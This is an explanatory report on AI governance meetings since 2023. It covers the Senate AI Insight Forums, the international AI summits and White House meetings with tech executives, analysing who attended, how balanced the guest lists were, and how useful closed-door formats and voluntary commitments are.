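# AI summits and Senate AI forums since 2023: who attends and what they achieve

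## The meetings of 2023 and those that followed

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly brought the heads of technology companies together with politicians, researchers and critics to discuss rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known meetings are the AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door sessions that four US senators hosted for their colleagues between September and December 2023, and the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). US presidents have also called company chiefs to the White House, Joe Biden in 2023 and Donald Trump in September 2026. None of these meetings can make law. They have mostly produced declarations by governments and promises by companies, and people who follow AI policy disagree about how valuable these are.

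### From Schumer's framework to the White House accord

On 21 June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, gave a speech in Washington presenting his plan for how Congress should deal with AI, the SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stands for security, accountability, democratic foundations and explainability, meaning that users should be able to find out why a system gave the answer it did. Schumer spent half of the speech on procedure. He argued that Congress could not keep up through committee hearings alone, with each member "asking questions five minutes at a time", according to the prepared text in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. At the forums, senators would listen to developers, executives, scientists, union leaders and sceptics around one table, while committees would still write the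 bills.

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July seven companies made eight public promises about matters such as testing models and labelling AI-generated content, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined them on 12 September. The White House called the promises a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

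The first AI Insight Forum met the next day. Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), on the news site Tech Policy Press, puts attendance at 22 guests and more than 65 of the 100 senators. Eight more forums followed, each on its own subject. According to Fortune (2023), the subjects included innovation, jobs, elections, copyright and "doomsday scenarios", and the series closed on 6 December with national security.

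Two of the forums took place on 1 November, the day the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people attended over two days, from governments, companies, universities and civil society (groups such as charities, unions and rights organisations). They discussed frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable of their time. On the first day 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration on the risks. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the text and the list of countries. On the second day some of the governments and companies agreed that states should take part in testing new models before release.

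South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. It took place mostly online, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), and 16 AI companies made new safety promises at the summit.

France dropped "Safety" from the title of the summit it hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, calling it the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries, and President Emmanuel Macron announced over €109 billion in investment pledges, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final declaration. In February 2026, India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the series in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New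 Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States signed this declaration, along with China and 84 other countries, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

The most recent meeting of this kind was a White House lunch on 29 September 2026 between Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies. Trump announced afterwards that the companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal and outside checks. "They understand that they have to self-police," he told reporters, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

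A government or a group of senators sent the invitations and set the agenda for every one of these meetings. The British, for example, published five objectives for Bletchley two months ahead. Industry supplied the famous guests, so people who call the meetings industry-led, as some do, are making a claim about influence, and others dispute it on those terms. The day before the first forum, Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, objected that the government was limiting who took part in the conversation. The news site Axios reported complaints that the guest list was heavy with technology executives, and Schumer's reply that the group was "balanced and diverse". Miller estimated that well-known technology company figures made up around 60 per cent of that first forum, which supports the critics' complaint about that day at least. The label arguably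 suits the 2026 accord best, because there the companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards among themselves.

### Four kinds of meeting

How much a meeting can achieve depends partly on its form. Congress ordinarily consults outsiders through hearings, which are formal committee sessions, usually public, in which legislators question witnesses on the record. The Senate forums, the summits and the White House meetings all differ from this format.

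| | Who convenes it | Who may speak | What the public gets | What can follow in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate forum | Four senators, led by Schumer | Guests, with the four hosts asking questions | Guest list, prepared remarks, some written statements | Nothing directly; committees must take it up |
| Committee hearing | The committee's chair | Witnesses, and the senators who question them | Usually an open session, then a transcript or recording | Nothing directly, but the same committee can work on a bill |
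| International summit | One or two host governments | Ministers, executives, academics, some civil society | Declarations and chairs' summaries | Nothing, unless countries legislate at home |
| White House meeting | The president or senior officials | Whoever the president invites | Announcements and the text of any promises | Orders to federal agencies, not duties on companies through the promises |

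Hearings have the most developed rules, which show what the other formats leave out. *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes them. Witnesses generally submit written testimony at least a day ahead, summarise it aloud and then take questions, which several committees limit to five minutes per senator in the first round. Any senator may put a witness under oath, though committees rarely do so when the subject is legislation. A transcript or recording must go online within 21 business days. The chair does not fully control the witness list, because on nearly every committee the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day, according to another Congressional Research Service guide from the same year. A committee can close a hearing to the public only by a vote and for reasons that Senate rules specify.

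Schumer's forums dropped most of this. According to the schedule that Axios obtained, they were "a dialogue between experts rather than a traditional committee hearing or briefing". At the first one, Schumer and the three co-hosts, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, guided the discussion, and the other senators could not speak or ask questions. There is no public transcript, so Miller had to piece the sessions together from official statements, interviews with guests and leaks. Most of what outsiders know about the forums comes from such sources. The looser format let guests speak more freely than witnesses at a hearing, but it also let the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, take up a notable amount of the fourth forum, a two-hour session with sixteen guests.

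A summit is more like a diplomatic conference that companies also attend. The Bletchley summit held eight roundtables on its first day, each with its own chair, and the British government published a list of points from each in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). One list records a discussion of restricting or even pausing some frontier development, but not who argued for or against it. Governments sign the formal declarations, and companies sign separate documents, as they did in Seoul. Neither kind of document is a treaty, and *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described the New Delhi declaration as a "non-binding agreement".

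White House meetings have the fewest rules. In 2023 officials published fact sheets and the full text of the companies' promises, while in 2026 Trump posted the one-page accord and the lunch seating plan on Truth Social. A president can direct federal agencies alone by signing an executive order, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Trump signed one the same day. It told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order had legal force, unlike the accord, which dealt with safety.

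### Four terms

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. A *binding rule* is a duty that a court or regulator can enforce. The companies that made the July 2023 promises meant them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Schumer also saw a weakness in relying on promises, because they cover only the companies willing to make them. After the first forum, he warned of "rogue companies" that would not go along and would drag the others down (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*).

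*Signalling* is acting to show others what one intends or what kind of actor one is. A used-car seller who calls the car sound is sending a signal, but a weak one, since a dishonest seller would say the same. Letting the buyer's own mechanic inspect the car is a *costly signal*, which is informative because a seller with a bad car would have too much to lose by allowing it. An executive who flies to a summit is also signalling, but a day of an executive's time costs a large company very little, so attendance alone is weak evidence of the company's intentions or character.

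*Regulatory capture* is the shaping of rules to serve the industry they should control. Suppose taxi owners win seats on the board that issues taxi licences, and the board then stops issuing new ones. The town still regulates its taxis, perhaps strictly, but for the benefit of existing owners. With AI, the worry is that a large company might want rules so light that they change nothing, or so heavy that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Guests at the eighth Senate forum argued about whether companies might want such heavy rules. Those who spoke to Miller recalled that the participants dismissed the idea quickly, though several people in the room worked for AI companies or invested in them.

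### What would count as success

The organisers had different aims. Schumer opened the first forum by speaking of "building a foundation for bipartisan AI policy that Congress can pass" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*). That aim is demanding, and anyone can check whether Congress met it. The British wanted, among other things, a shared understanding of the risks and a way for countries to go on cooperating. These aims are much easier to meet. *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, from the German Marshall Fund think tank, suggested judging the forums in the short term by whether a diverse range of experts gave lawmakers a full picture, and in the long term by whether lawmakers then made informed policy.

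The short-term measure is probably too easy, since a well-run seminar would meet it. Laws are an imperfect measure too. Congress might have passed the same law without any forum, or a forum might have improved a law that passed years later. Company promises are also imperfect, because a company can keep one by doing what it had already planned, and a promise that did change its conduct may last only as long as the company finds it convenient. What would have to happen after such a meeting for it to have achieved something?

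## Who was invited and who was left out

The outcome of these meetings depended first on who attended, which the organisers decided. Even among those who attended, some had no right to speak, and others spoke freely but had no say over the resulting text.

Schumer chose his three co-hosts for the Senate forums, according to Axios (2023). He also personally called many of the guests to invite them, according to two people who worked with different participants and spoke to Government Technology, a magazine for public officials. The magazine also reported that Amazon was invited but declined, citing a board meeting.

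In the policy roadmap they later published as the Senate AI Working Group, the four hosts said they had wanted a mix of companies that build, use and supply AI, from start-ups to established firms, along with academics, think tanks, unions and civil rights leaders. They gave no numbers for any group. At a hearing, the minority party can call its own witnesses. Other senators had no similar right at the forums, although two of the four hosts were Republicans, then the minority party.

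### Counting the first forum

The first AI Insight Forum had 22 guests. In The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*, the number of technology chief executives among them is 13, and it is just as easy to arrive at 14. The difference comes down to a few people whom one could put in more than one group. The technology news site VentureBeat published the list with everyone's titles, and the guests sort roughly like this:

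| Group | Guests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of technology companies | Altman (OpenAI), Delangue (Hugging Face), Huang (Nvidia), Karp (Palantir), Krishna (IBM), Musk (X and Tesla), Nadella (Microsoft), Pichai (Google), Zuckerberg (Meta) | 9 |
| Former chief executives of technology companies | Gates (Microsoft), Schmidt (Google) | 2 |
| Co-founder of a technology company | Clark (Anthropic) | 1 |
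| Heads of trade associations | Fanning (aerospace), Rivkin (film studios) | 2 |
| Union presidents | Shuler (AFL-CIO, the main US union federation), Stiehm (Writers Guild), Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers) | 3 |
| Heads of civil rights groups | Murguía (UnidosUS), Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) | 2 |
| Researchers and technology critics | Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Harris (Center for Humane Technology), Raji (University of California, Berkeley) | 3 |

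Only nine of the 22 guests were running a technology company at the time. Adding Gates, Schmidt and Clark gives the technology industry 12 seats, a little over half. A count of 14 also has to include Fanning and Rivkin, who both had "CEO" in their titles but represented aerospace manufacturers and film studios. A count of 13 includes one person beyond the 12, but it isn't clear who. It could be Fanning, whose members build a good deal of technology, or Chowdhury, who ran a nonprofit. Counts of 13 and 14 are therefore roughly right for guests from business but too high for technology chief executives.

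The critics' complaint holds up under the stricter count. Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* quotes Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, calling the forum a chance for the industry to "lobby Congress without anybody to push back against them". That goes too far, since the president of the AFL-CIO and seven other people from unions, civil rights groups and research were there to do so. But one of the nine chief executives, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, also wrote that the guest list "might not be the most representative and inclusive". All 14 business guests were men, and seven of the other eight guests were women.

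Joe Hoellerer, who worked for a trade association whose members include Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, gave Seddiq the industry's answer that AI "isn't a monolith". He had a point. Counting seats treats the executives as a bloc, but they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Musk had warned loudly about the dangers, Zuckerberg was an optimist, and Delangue favoured open models that several of the others were not making. They probably agreed more about how much a company should pay when its product causes harm, and a senator would have had to listen to the other eight for a different view on that.

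Every guest had three minutes to speak, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). That would give the technology industry 36 minutes, the trade associations six, and everyone else 24. These totals cover only the set remarks. Without a transcript, nobody outside the room can tell whether the discussion was more or less balanced than the guest list.

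The official list, in the appendix to the Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, has 31 names for the first forum, nine more than VentureBeat's. Seddiq's account of the format explains most of the gap: all 22 guests were to attend in the morning, and some executives planned to leave at lunch and have a deputy take over. Five of the nine extra names are senior people at Microsoft, Google, Meta, Tesla and Palantir, whose chief executives were all on the morning list. The other four are colleagues of Harris, Murguía, Rivkin and Schmidt.

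### The other eight forums

The later forums were smaller and had fewer famous guests. Miller's tracker lists who attended each one, and the table gives the total number of guests, the union representatives among them and the senators who came.

| Forum (2023) | Guests | From unions | Senators listed besides the four hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural, 13 September | 22 | 3 | More than 65, counting the hosts |
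| 2. Innovation, 24 October | 21 | 0, or 1 with the AFL-CIO Technology Institute | No list |
| 3. Workforce, 1 November | 15 | 5 | No list |
| 4. High-impact uses, 1 November | 16 | 1 | No list |
| 5. Elections, 8 November | 18 | 0 | 11 over the two forums that day |
| 6. Privacy and liability, 8 November | 16 | 1 | (as above) |
| 7. Transparency and copyright, 29 November | 19 | 3 | 5 |
| 8. Extreme risks, 6 December | 17 | 0, or 1 with the AFL-CIO Technology Institute | 2 |
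| 9. National security, 6 December | 21 | 1 | 5 |

After the seventh forum, Miller counted 127 attendees, of whom 13, or about one in ten, came from labour unions. The lists show 14, counting Amanda Ballantyne, director of the AFL-CIO's technology institute. Five of the 13 attended the workforce forum, so union leaders were rare at the other sessions, except the one on copyright.

The guests column adds up to 165, which matches the total for the whole series in *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023). Karp, Fanning and Schmidt came to both the first and last forums, and Ballantyne came to the second and eighth, so the 165 seats went to 161 different people. The official appendix has 174 entries, covering 169 different people, because it includes the deputies from the first day. All of these counts are consistent with the hosts' own figure of "more than 150 experts".

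Industry's share of the seats fell after the first forum. Across the first six forums, Miller counted 44 of the 108 attendees as industry, nearly 40 as civil society and 14 as academia. If about 13 of those 44 were at the first forum, industry had roughly 31 of the 86 seats at the next five, a little over a third. Miller's civil society category was broad, including the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as unions and voting rights groups. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance of the first and glad that later ones had more diverse guests, but she pointed out that the first was the one most people saw. Mike Capps, the chief executive of an AI company, who attended the seventh, said that by the end there were "a lot of folks who do real work".

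The balance of guests depended heavily on a forum's subject. The workforce forum had 15 guests, five of them from unions representing telecoms workers, electricians, nurses, hotel staff and food workers. Miller classed the rest as four people from the technology industry, three academics and three from think tanks. The national security forum had 21 guests. Two came from civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one came from a union of engineers and technical staff. Miller judged it perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums.

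That judgement is more about the shortage of critics than the number of company seats. Nine of the 21 guests worked for technology firms, defence contractors or investors, a smaller share than the industry had on the first day. But the rest were mostly think tank experts, retired officers and former officials, and only three came from organisations whose role is to raise objections. When company representatives asked the government to make "big bets" on AI, one of the three, union president Matthew Biggs, reminded them that they were talking about billions of dollars of taxpayers' money. Yet according to Miller, the session hardly touched on whether the military should buy more AI at all. The three sceptics could respond to others' points but had little chance to change the subject, as Schumer had opened by talking about competition with China and put his first few questions to Schmidt.

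Some people complained of being left out altogether. After the second forum, Justine Bateman, a film director and member of the actors' union, noted that only one of the 43 guests so far had been an artist, the head of the Writers Guild. The seventh forum included leaders of the actors', stage workers' and journalists' unions, the musician Rick Beato, and representatives of the studios and a record company. It is unclear whether Bateman's complaint influenced the guest list, since copyright was on Schumer's list of subjects from the start.

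Critics also objected to some of the people who were invited. Hoan Ton-That, whose company Clearview AI built its facial recognition system from people's photographs without their consent, was a guest at the fourth forum. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future said this was "like inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. Schumer did not respond to the newspaper's questions about Clearview. Senators who want to regulate facial recognition have reason to question someone who sells it, but that is a stronger argument for inviting him to a hearing, where any committee member can question him in public.

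Neither the press nor the public could attend. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses national AI policies, had already written to Schumer in June to object to closed briefings on AI, arguing that Congress should do such work in the open.

### The senators who came

More than 65 senators attended the first forum by Miller's count, and more than 60 by Schumer's, according to The Hill. A few refused to go, including Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had helped lead a public hearing on AI legislation the day before and who objected to the guest list. Warren attended but complained that senators sat and asked no questions, Confino (2023) reported in Fortune. Only the hosts could ask questions throughout the series, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

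Fewer senators were attending by December. Miller's tracker lists six at the eighth forum (the four hosts, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla) and nine at the ninth, including the hosts. Part of the reason is probably that many senators came in September to see Musk, Gates and Zuckerberg in one room.

The Senate may still have been paying attention. A senator who cannot ask anything loses little by sending an aide, and aides do much of the drafting of bills. At the seventh forum, Capps saw around 80 congressional staff taking notes, and senators who were not on the panel coming and going. The attendance lists name senators who attended some part of a session, so they do not show how long anyone stayed, and they could easily have missed someone who stood at the back for ten minutes.

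The near absence of Republicans from the later sessions looks like a worse sign than the fall in attendance, because the series was meant to prepare laws that both parties could support. Between 8 November and 6 December, Miller listed 15 different senators besides the hosts. Thirteen were Democrats, one was an independent, Angus King, and one was a Republican, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. Republicans had attended earlier forums. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she learned a lot at the first, and a reporter saw J.D. Vance going into the second. Republican staff may well have been in the room at the later sessions.

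### Bletchley Park and the open letter

The host government of an international summit invites organisations and other governments, which choose whom to send. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees for Bletchley Park, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries for a meeting of about 150 people. The entries are 27 governments other than the UK's, seven international bodies such as the United Nations, 40 companies and related organisations, and 46 academic and civil society organisations.

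American companies had the strongest presence in the industry group, with 20 of the 40 organisations headquartered in the United States, according to *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, an article by the British technology news site UKTN. The article classed 34 of the 40 as technology companies, 18 of them large and established. The other six included trade bodies such as techUK.

On paper, academia and civil society were the biggest group at Bletchley, ahead of industry. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 civil society organisations told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in an open letter that he had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, organised the letter with campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty,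 Privacy International, the AFL-CIO and the main European and international union confederations, according to FE News' *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

The letter and the list can both be right, because most of the 46 organisations were universities, research institutes, national academies and policy think tanks. About 17 were universities or parts of universities, and several of the institutes and think tanks specialised in the risks of advanced AI, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The label also covered the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is a British government funding body, and Cohere for AI, the research lab of a company that had its own place on the industry list. The 46 included no trade unions and none of the big human rights organisations that signed the letter. Rights work was still represented by the African Commission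 on Human and People's Rights and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

Two of the signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, also had places. This is consistent with the letter, which described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" rather than absent. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that unions lacked "proper representation", and the government's own list supports that narrower complaint.

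The letter also criticized the agenda, which explains much of the guest list. The government chose to discuss frontier models, and the people who know most about those models work at the companies that build them or in the small research field that studies their dangers. The signatories wanted to discuss workers fired by algorithms, loan applicants unfairly profiled by them, and police use of discredited prediction software. A summit on those subjects would have needed unions and rights groups, as Schumer's workforce forum did.

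### New Delhi

India did much more to let people in. The government set up working groups and expert groups before the summit of February 2026, gave official status to other organisations' events, and opened the summit to the general public. One side event drew more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) credits India with creating more openings for researchers and campaigners from poorer countries, who had often been missing from such meetings.

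They argue, though, that this did little to connect what those people said with what governments decided. Civil society could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. They call the general problem a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. They found something similar in Paris a year earlier, where groups outside government sat on a steering committee and in working groups, with varying effect, but had only restricted access to the main summit.

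Hickok and colleagues have a stake in this question, since they work to get civil society a larger role in technology policy and helped run the side event with the 400 guests. The exclusion on the day of the speech is a fact that others could confirm, but the lack of influence is harder to establish. That would require checking how many of the working groups' proposals, which India has published, appeared in the declaration or in later decisions, and Hickok and colleagues do not report doing this. They do grant that broader participation has helped put subjects such as inclusion and unequal access to AI on the summits' agendas, which is a form of influence, though well short of a role in the drafting.

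Hickok and colleagues think part of the problem is that nobody runs the summits as a series. There is no secretariat, no standard way to take in outside contributions and no transparent process for choosing the next host, so each government makes its own rules. Companies with a policy office in every capital can cope with this, but small rights groups have to raise money for travel before they know what they will be allowed to do at the summit. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only at New Delhi, and Hickok and colleagues expect fewer participants from poorer countries in Geneva unless someone makes a deliberate effort to bring them.

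### The White House lunch of 2026

According to Arab News, two of the 31 guests at Trump's lunch on 29 September 2026 were women. They were Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD. Musk and Huang sat on either side of the president, with Pichai and Zuckerberg close by. The guests came from most of the AI business, including chips, cloud computing, networking, cybersecurity and model development, according to Eastern Eye (2026).

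Several cabinet officials and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also attended. None of the guests these outlets named came from a union, a rights group or a university. At the first Senate forum, which people criticised as an industry gathering, eight of the 22 attendees did.

Far fewer people signed the voluntary accord than attended the lunch. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* lists Trump and six executives as signatories: Pichai of Google, Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* confirms the six companies. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Alex Karp of Palantir and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign.

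Guests at the Senate forums could advise, but four senators controlled the roadmap. At the White House, as in Seoul, the companies signed the commitments they would have to keep. Those involved did not all want the same thing, since Amodei has pushed for government guardrails while Trump prefers light regulation. But people outside the industry who wanted stricter terms had to hope that one of the companies would ask for them.

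## The case for the meetings: lawmakers learn and agreement forms

However the organisers share out the seats, a private meeting with company chiefs needs some justification when Congress already has committees that can call the same people as witnesses. Schumer and his three co-hosts defended the Senate forums in speeches and interviews, and their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Most legislators know too little about AI to write good rules for it.
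2. The people who build and study AI have the knowledge that legislators lack.
3. Experts and senators talk more frankly in private than at a hearing.
4. Senators from both parties will find it easier to write a law together once they share a picture of the problem.

Schumer made most of this case in the June 2023 speech that launched his plan (transcribed in CSIS, 2023). He argued that Congress has a long history to draw on when it deals with labour, health care or defence, but that with AI it was in many ways "starting from scratch". Even the experts, he said, were unsure which questions legislators should ask. Ordinary hearings "won't be enough" because AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. He wanted experts with opposing views to "forge consensus about the way to go" and do years of work in months.

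Confino (2023) reports in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that Schumer defended the format in September by comparing it to the process behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The comparison is loose because that law mostly gave money to chipmakers and researchers, and senators usually find it easier to agree on spending than on restricting companies.

### How much senators had to learn, and from whom

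Congress knew more about AI than Schumer's speech implied. The German Marshall Fund objected to the phrase "starting from scratch" because federal agencies and Congress had already done considerable work on AI. Three Senate panels held hearings on AI in the week of the first forum alone. Axios (2023) reported that Gary Peters, who chaired the Homeland Security committee, noted that several of the bills he had worked on had already passed.

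Those senators were specialists, though. Hearings mainly inform the members of the committee that holds them, while the forums were open to all 100 senators. Cynthia Lummis told reporters that she had expected "a nothingburger" and had learned a lot. Schumer claimed, in remarks published by Senate Democrats, that the "vast majority of the Senate" left knowing a lot more, but he had no way of measuring that on the day. Lummis's account is better evidence because she was not a host.

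Young later explained the choice of format in an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argued that a hearing lasts two or three hours, which often isn't enough time for members to get deeply into an issue. But most of the forums were no longer than that. The second took three hours for 21 guests. The fourth took two hours for 16, or seven and a half minutes per guest, including the hosts' questions. Dominique Harrison, a guest who wanted to say more about bias in lending, told Miller there wasn't enough time for her to raise her hand again.

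The people who build AI know things about it that senators do not, but writing rules also takes knowledge of what happens to people when companies sell the technology. Much of that knowledge came from guests outside the companies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued at the fourth forum that some tools, such as software that screens job candidates by analysing video of them, don't appear to work for anyone, which a company selling such software is unlikely to volunteer. The sixth forum discussed who should pay for harm when one company supplies the training data, another develops the model and a third builds the application. According to Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, most guests agreed that whoever was best placed to prevent the harm should pay, a principle that a senator could use in drafting a liability bill.

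Company guests had expertise, but they also had a financial interest in AI. At the eighth forum, Schumer asked all seventeen guests to give their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, in thirty seconds or less. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Russell was not a neutral observer, since he had signed a petition to pause the training of the most powerful models. Still, a senator without technical training would have had trouble telling expertise from self-interest in such short answers.

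### Closed doors and candour

Rounds wanted to keep the public out to avoid "grandstanding" in front of cameras and to let lawmakers feel "comfortable" asking about a subject they might not know well, according to NBC News Clone's *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, a repost of an NBC News report. Both reasons are sensible. Lazzaro recalled that members of Congress were mocked for their misinformed questions to Zuckerberg at a televised hearing in 2018. Mike Capps, a guest at the seventh forum, thought that the privacy helped and that nobody was trying for a partisan moment on television.

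Most senators, however, could submit questions only in writing. If the doors were closed to spare senators the embarrassment of asking a naive question, this rule removed most of the benefit. John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, called the arrangement inefficient for this reason.

Warren made the best-known objection, that "tech billionaires" wanted to "lobby Congress behind closed doors with no questions asked" (Tech Brew, 2023). She thought the executives wanted rules that would keep them dominant, and she could not see why the hosts had barred the press. She objected to both the secrecy and the lack of questions, but the hosts could have kept the cameras out and still let her question Zuckerberg, with whom she had clashed many times.

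They did have a practical excuse at the first forum. If each of the 65 or so senators there had taken the usual five minutes, questions would have filled nearly five and a half of the event's roughly six hours. The excuse was much weaker by December, when few senators were still coming.

Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress had always done its business "in the sunshine", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation* (2023). Bernie Sanders, who criticizes big companies as strongly as Warren does, thought that an exchange of ideas was fine. Schumer replied that he had wanted an "unvarnished" conversation the first time and that some later forums would be open to the public, but all nine were closed.

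It is hard to tell whether the privacy made anyone franker. The remarks that leaked from the first forum were close to what the guests were already saying in public. Musk talked about the risk to humanity's existence and Zuckerberg about open models. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed licences for AI, and his company already preferred rules on particular risky uses. More candid remarks might never have leaked. One person who described the discussion to Jalonick and O'Brien did so anonymously because of the forum's rules.

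Senator Schumer's office published statements by at least 18 of the 21 guests in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and it was still posting guests' statements after the eighth forum. The statements show what each guest wanted senators to hear, but not which claims the hosts challenged or how guests replied. Outsiders know how the union president Matthew Biggs answered the calls for "big bets" on AI only because he told Miller afterwards.

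Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) make the most recent case against the format in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Both had objected to it in a June 2023 letter to Schumer. They point out that the Senate has released no comprehensive record of the discussions, so the press and public could not assess the executives' claims. That seems right, and it matters even if everyone in the room was sincere, because nobody outside could correct an honest mistake.

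Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the secrecy was one reason several AI bills failed, because the public never understood the proposals or why they were needed. This is harder to accept, since committees were holding ordinary hearings on AI at the same time, and Hickok and Rotenberg themselves mention that Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Open forums would probably have informed more people, but that doesn't mean the bills would have passed.

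### The show of hands

At the first forum, Schumer asked everyone, "Is government needed to play a role in regulating AI?" All the guests raised their hands. He told reporters that this gave Congress "a message" that it had to try to act, and he opened the second forum by reminding the new guests of that show of hands.

But a "role" could mean many things. Someone who wanted a federal agency to license AI models could raise a hand, and so could someone who wanted existing agencies to apply existing law. Microsoft had endorsed licensing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia planned to tell senators to examine existing laws before passing new ones, a source close to the company told Axios. Both companies' chiefs could honestly say yes without giving anything up. It would also have been awkward for anyone to keep a hand down in front of more than 60 senators.

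The disagreements came out the same day. Asked about a proposal from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a new federal agency to license certain kinds of AI, Schumer conceded that "no consensus emerged yet", according to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer's first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators* describes a debate over whether to create an AI agency or use existing ones. Rounds suggested a pool of experts for agencies to share. Fox News's *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts* (Elkind, 2023) reports that Rounds, one of the two senators leading the meeting, had also told the guests that how the government should regulate AI, if at all, was still a matter of debate. The show of hands was supposed to have settled whether it should.

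Senators would have learned more from a narrower question. If Schumer had asked whether a company should need a licence before releasing a powerful model, Microsoft and IBM would presumably have disagreed, and the senators could have asked each of them why. An attendee did report one agreement with some substance, telling Jalonick and O'Brien that there seemed to be broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, which is at least a starting point for a bill.

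Guests agreed more easily on public funding. At the first forum, Eric Schmidt proposed $32 billion for AI innovation, according to Rumman Chowdhury, another guest. In closing remarks published by Senate Democrats, Schumer said almost all the experts at the second forum had called for sustained federal investment. Taxpayers would have paid for it, so the guests gave up very little by agreeing.

The raised hands had some use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who attended the second forum, told Miller that they set a baseline, so the question became what to regulate and how. But he also told VentureBeat that he wished the forum had spent more time on specific regulatory frameworks. Another guest, the software executive Evan Smith, said that creating a new federal agency to license "all things AI" was among the most extreme positions he heard, and he was glad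 that others objected. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a narrower version of that idea six weeks earlier.

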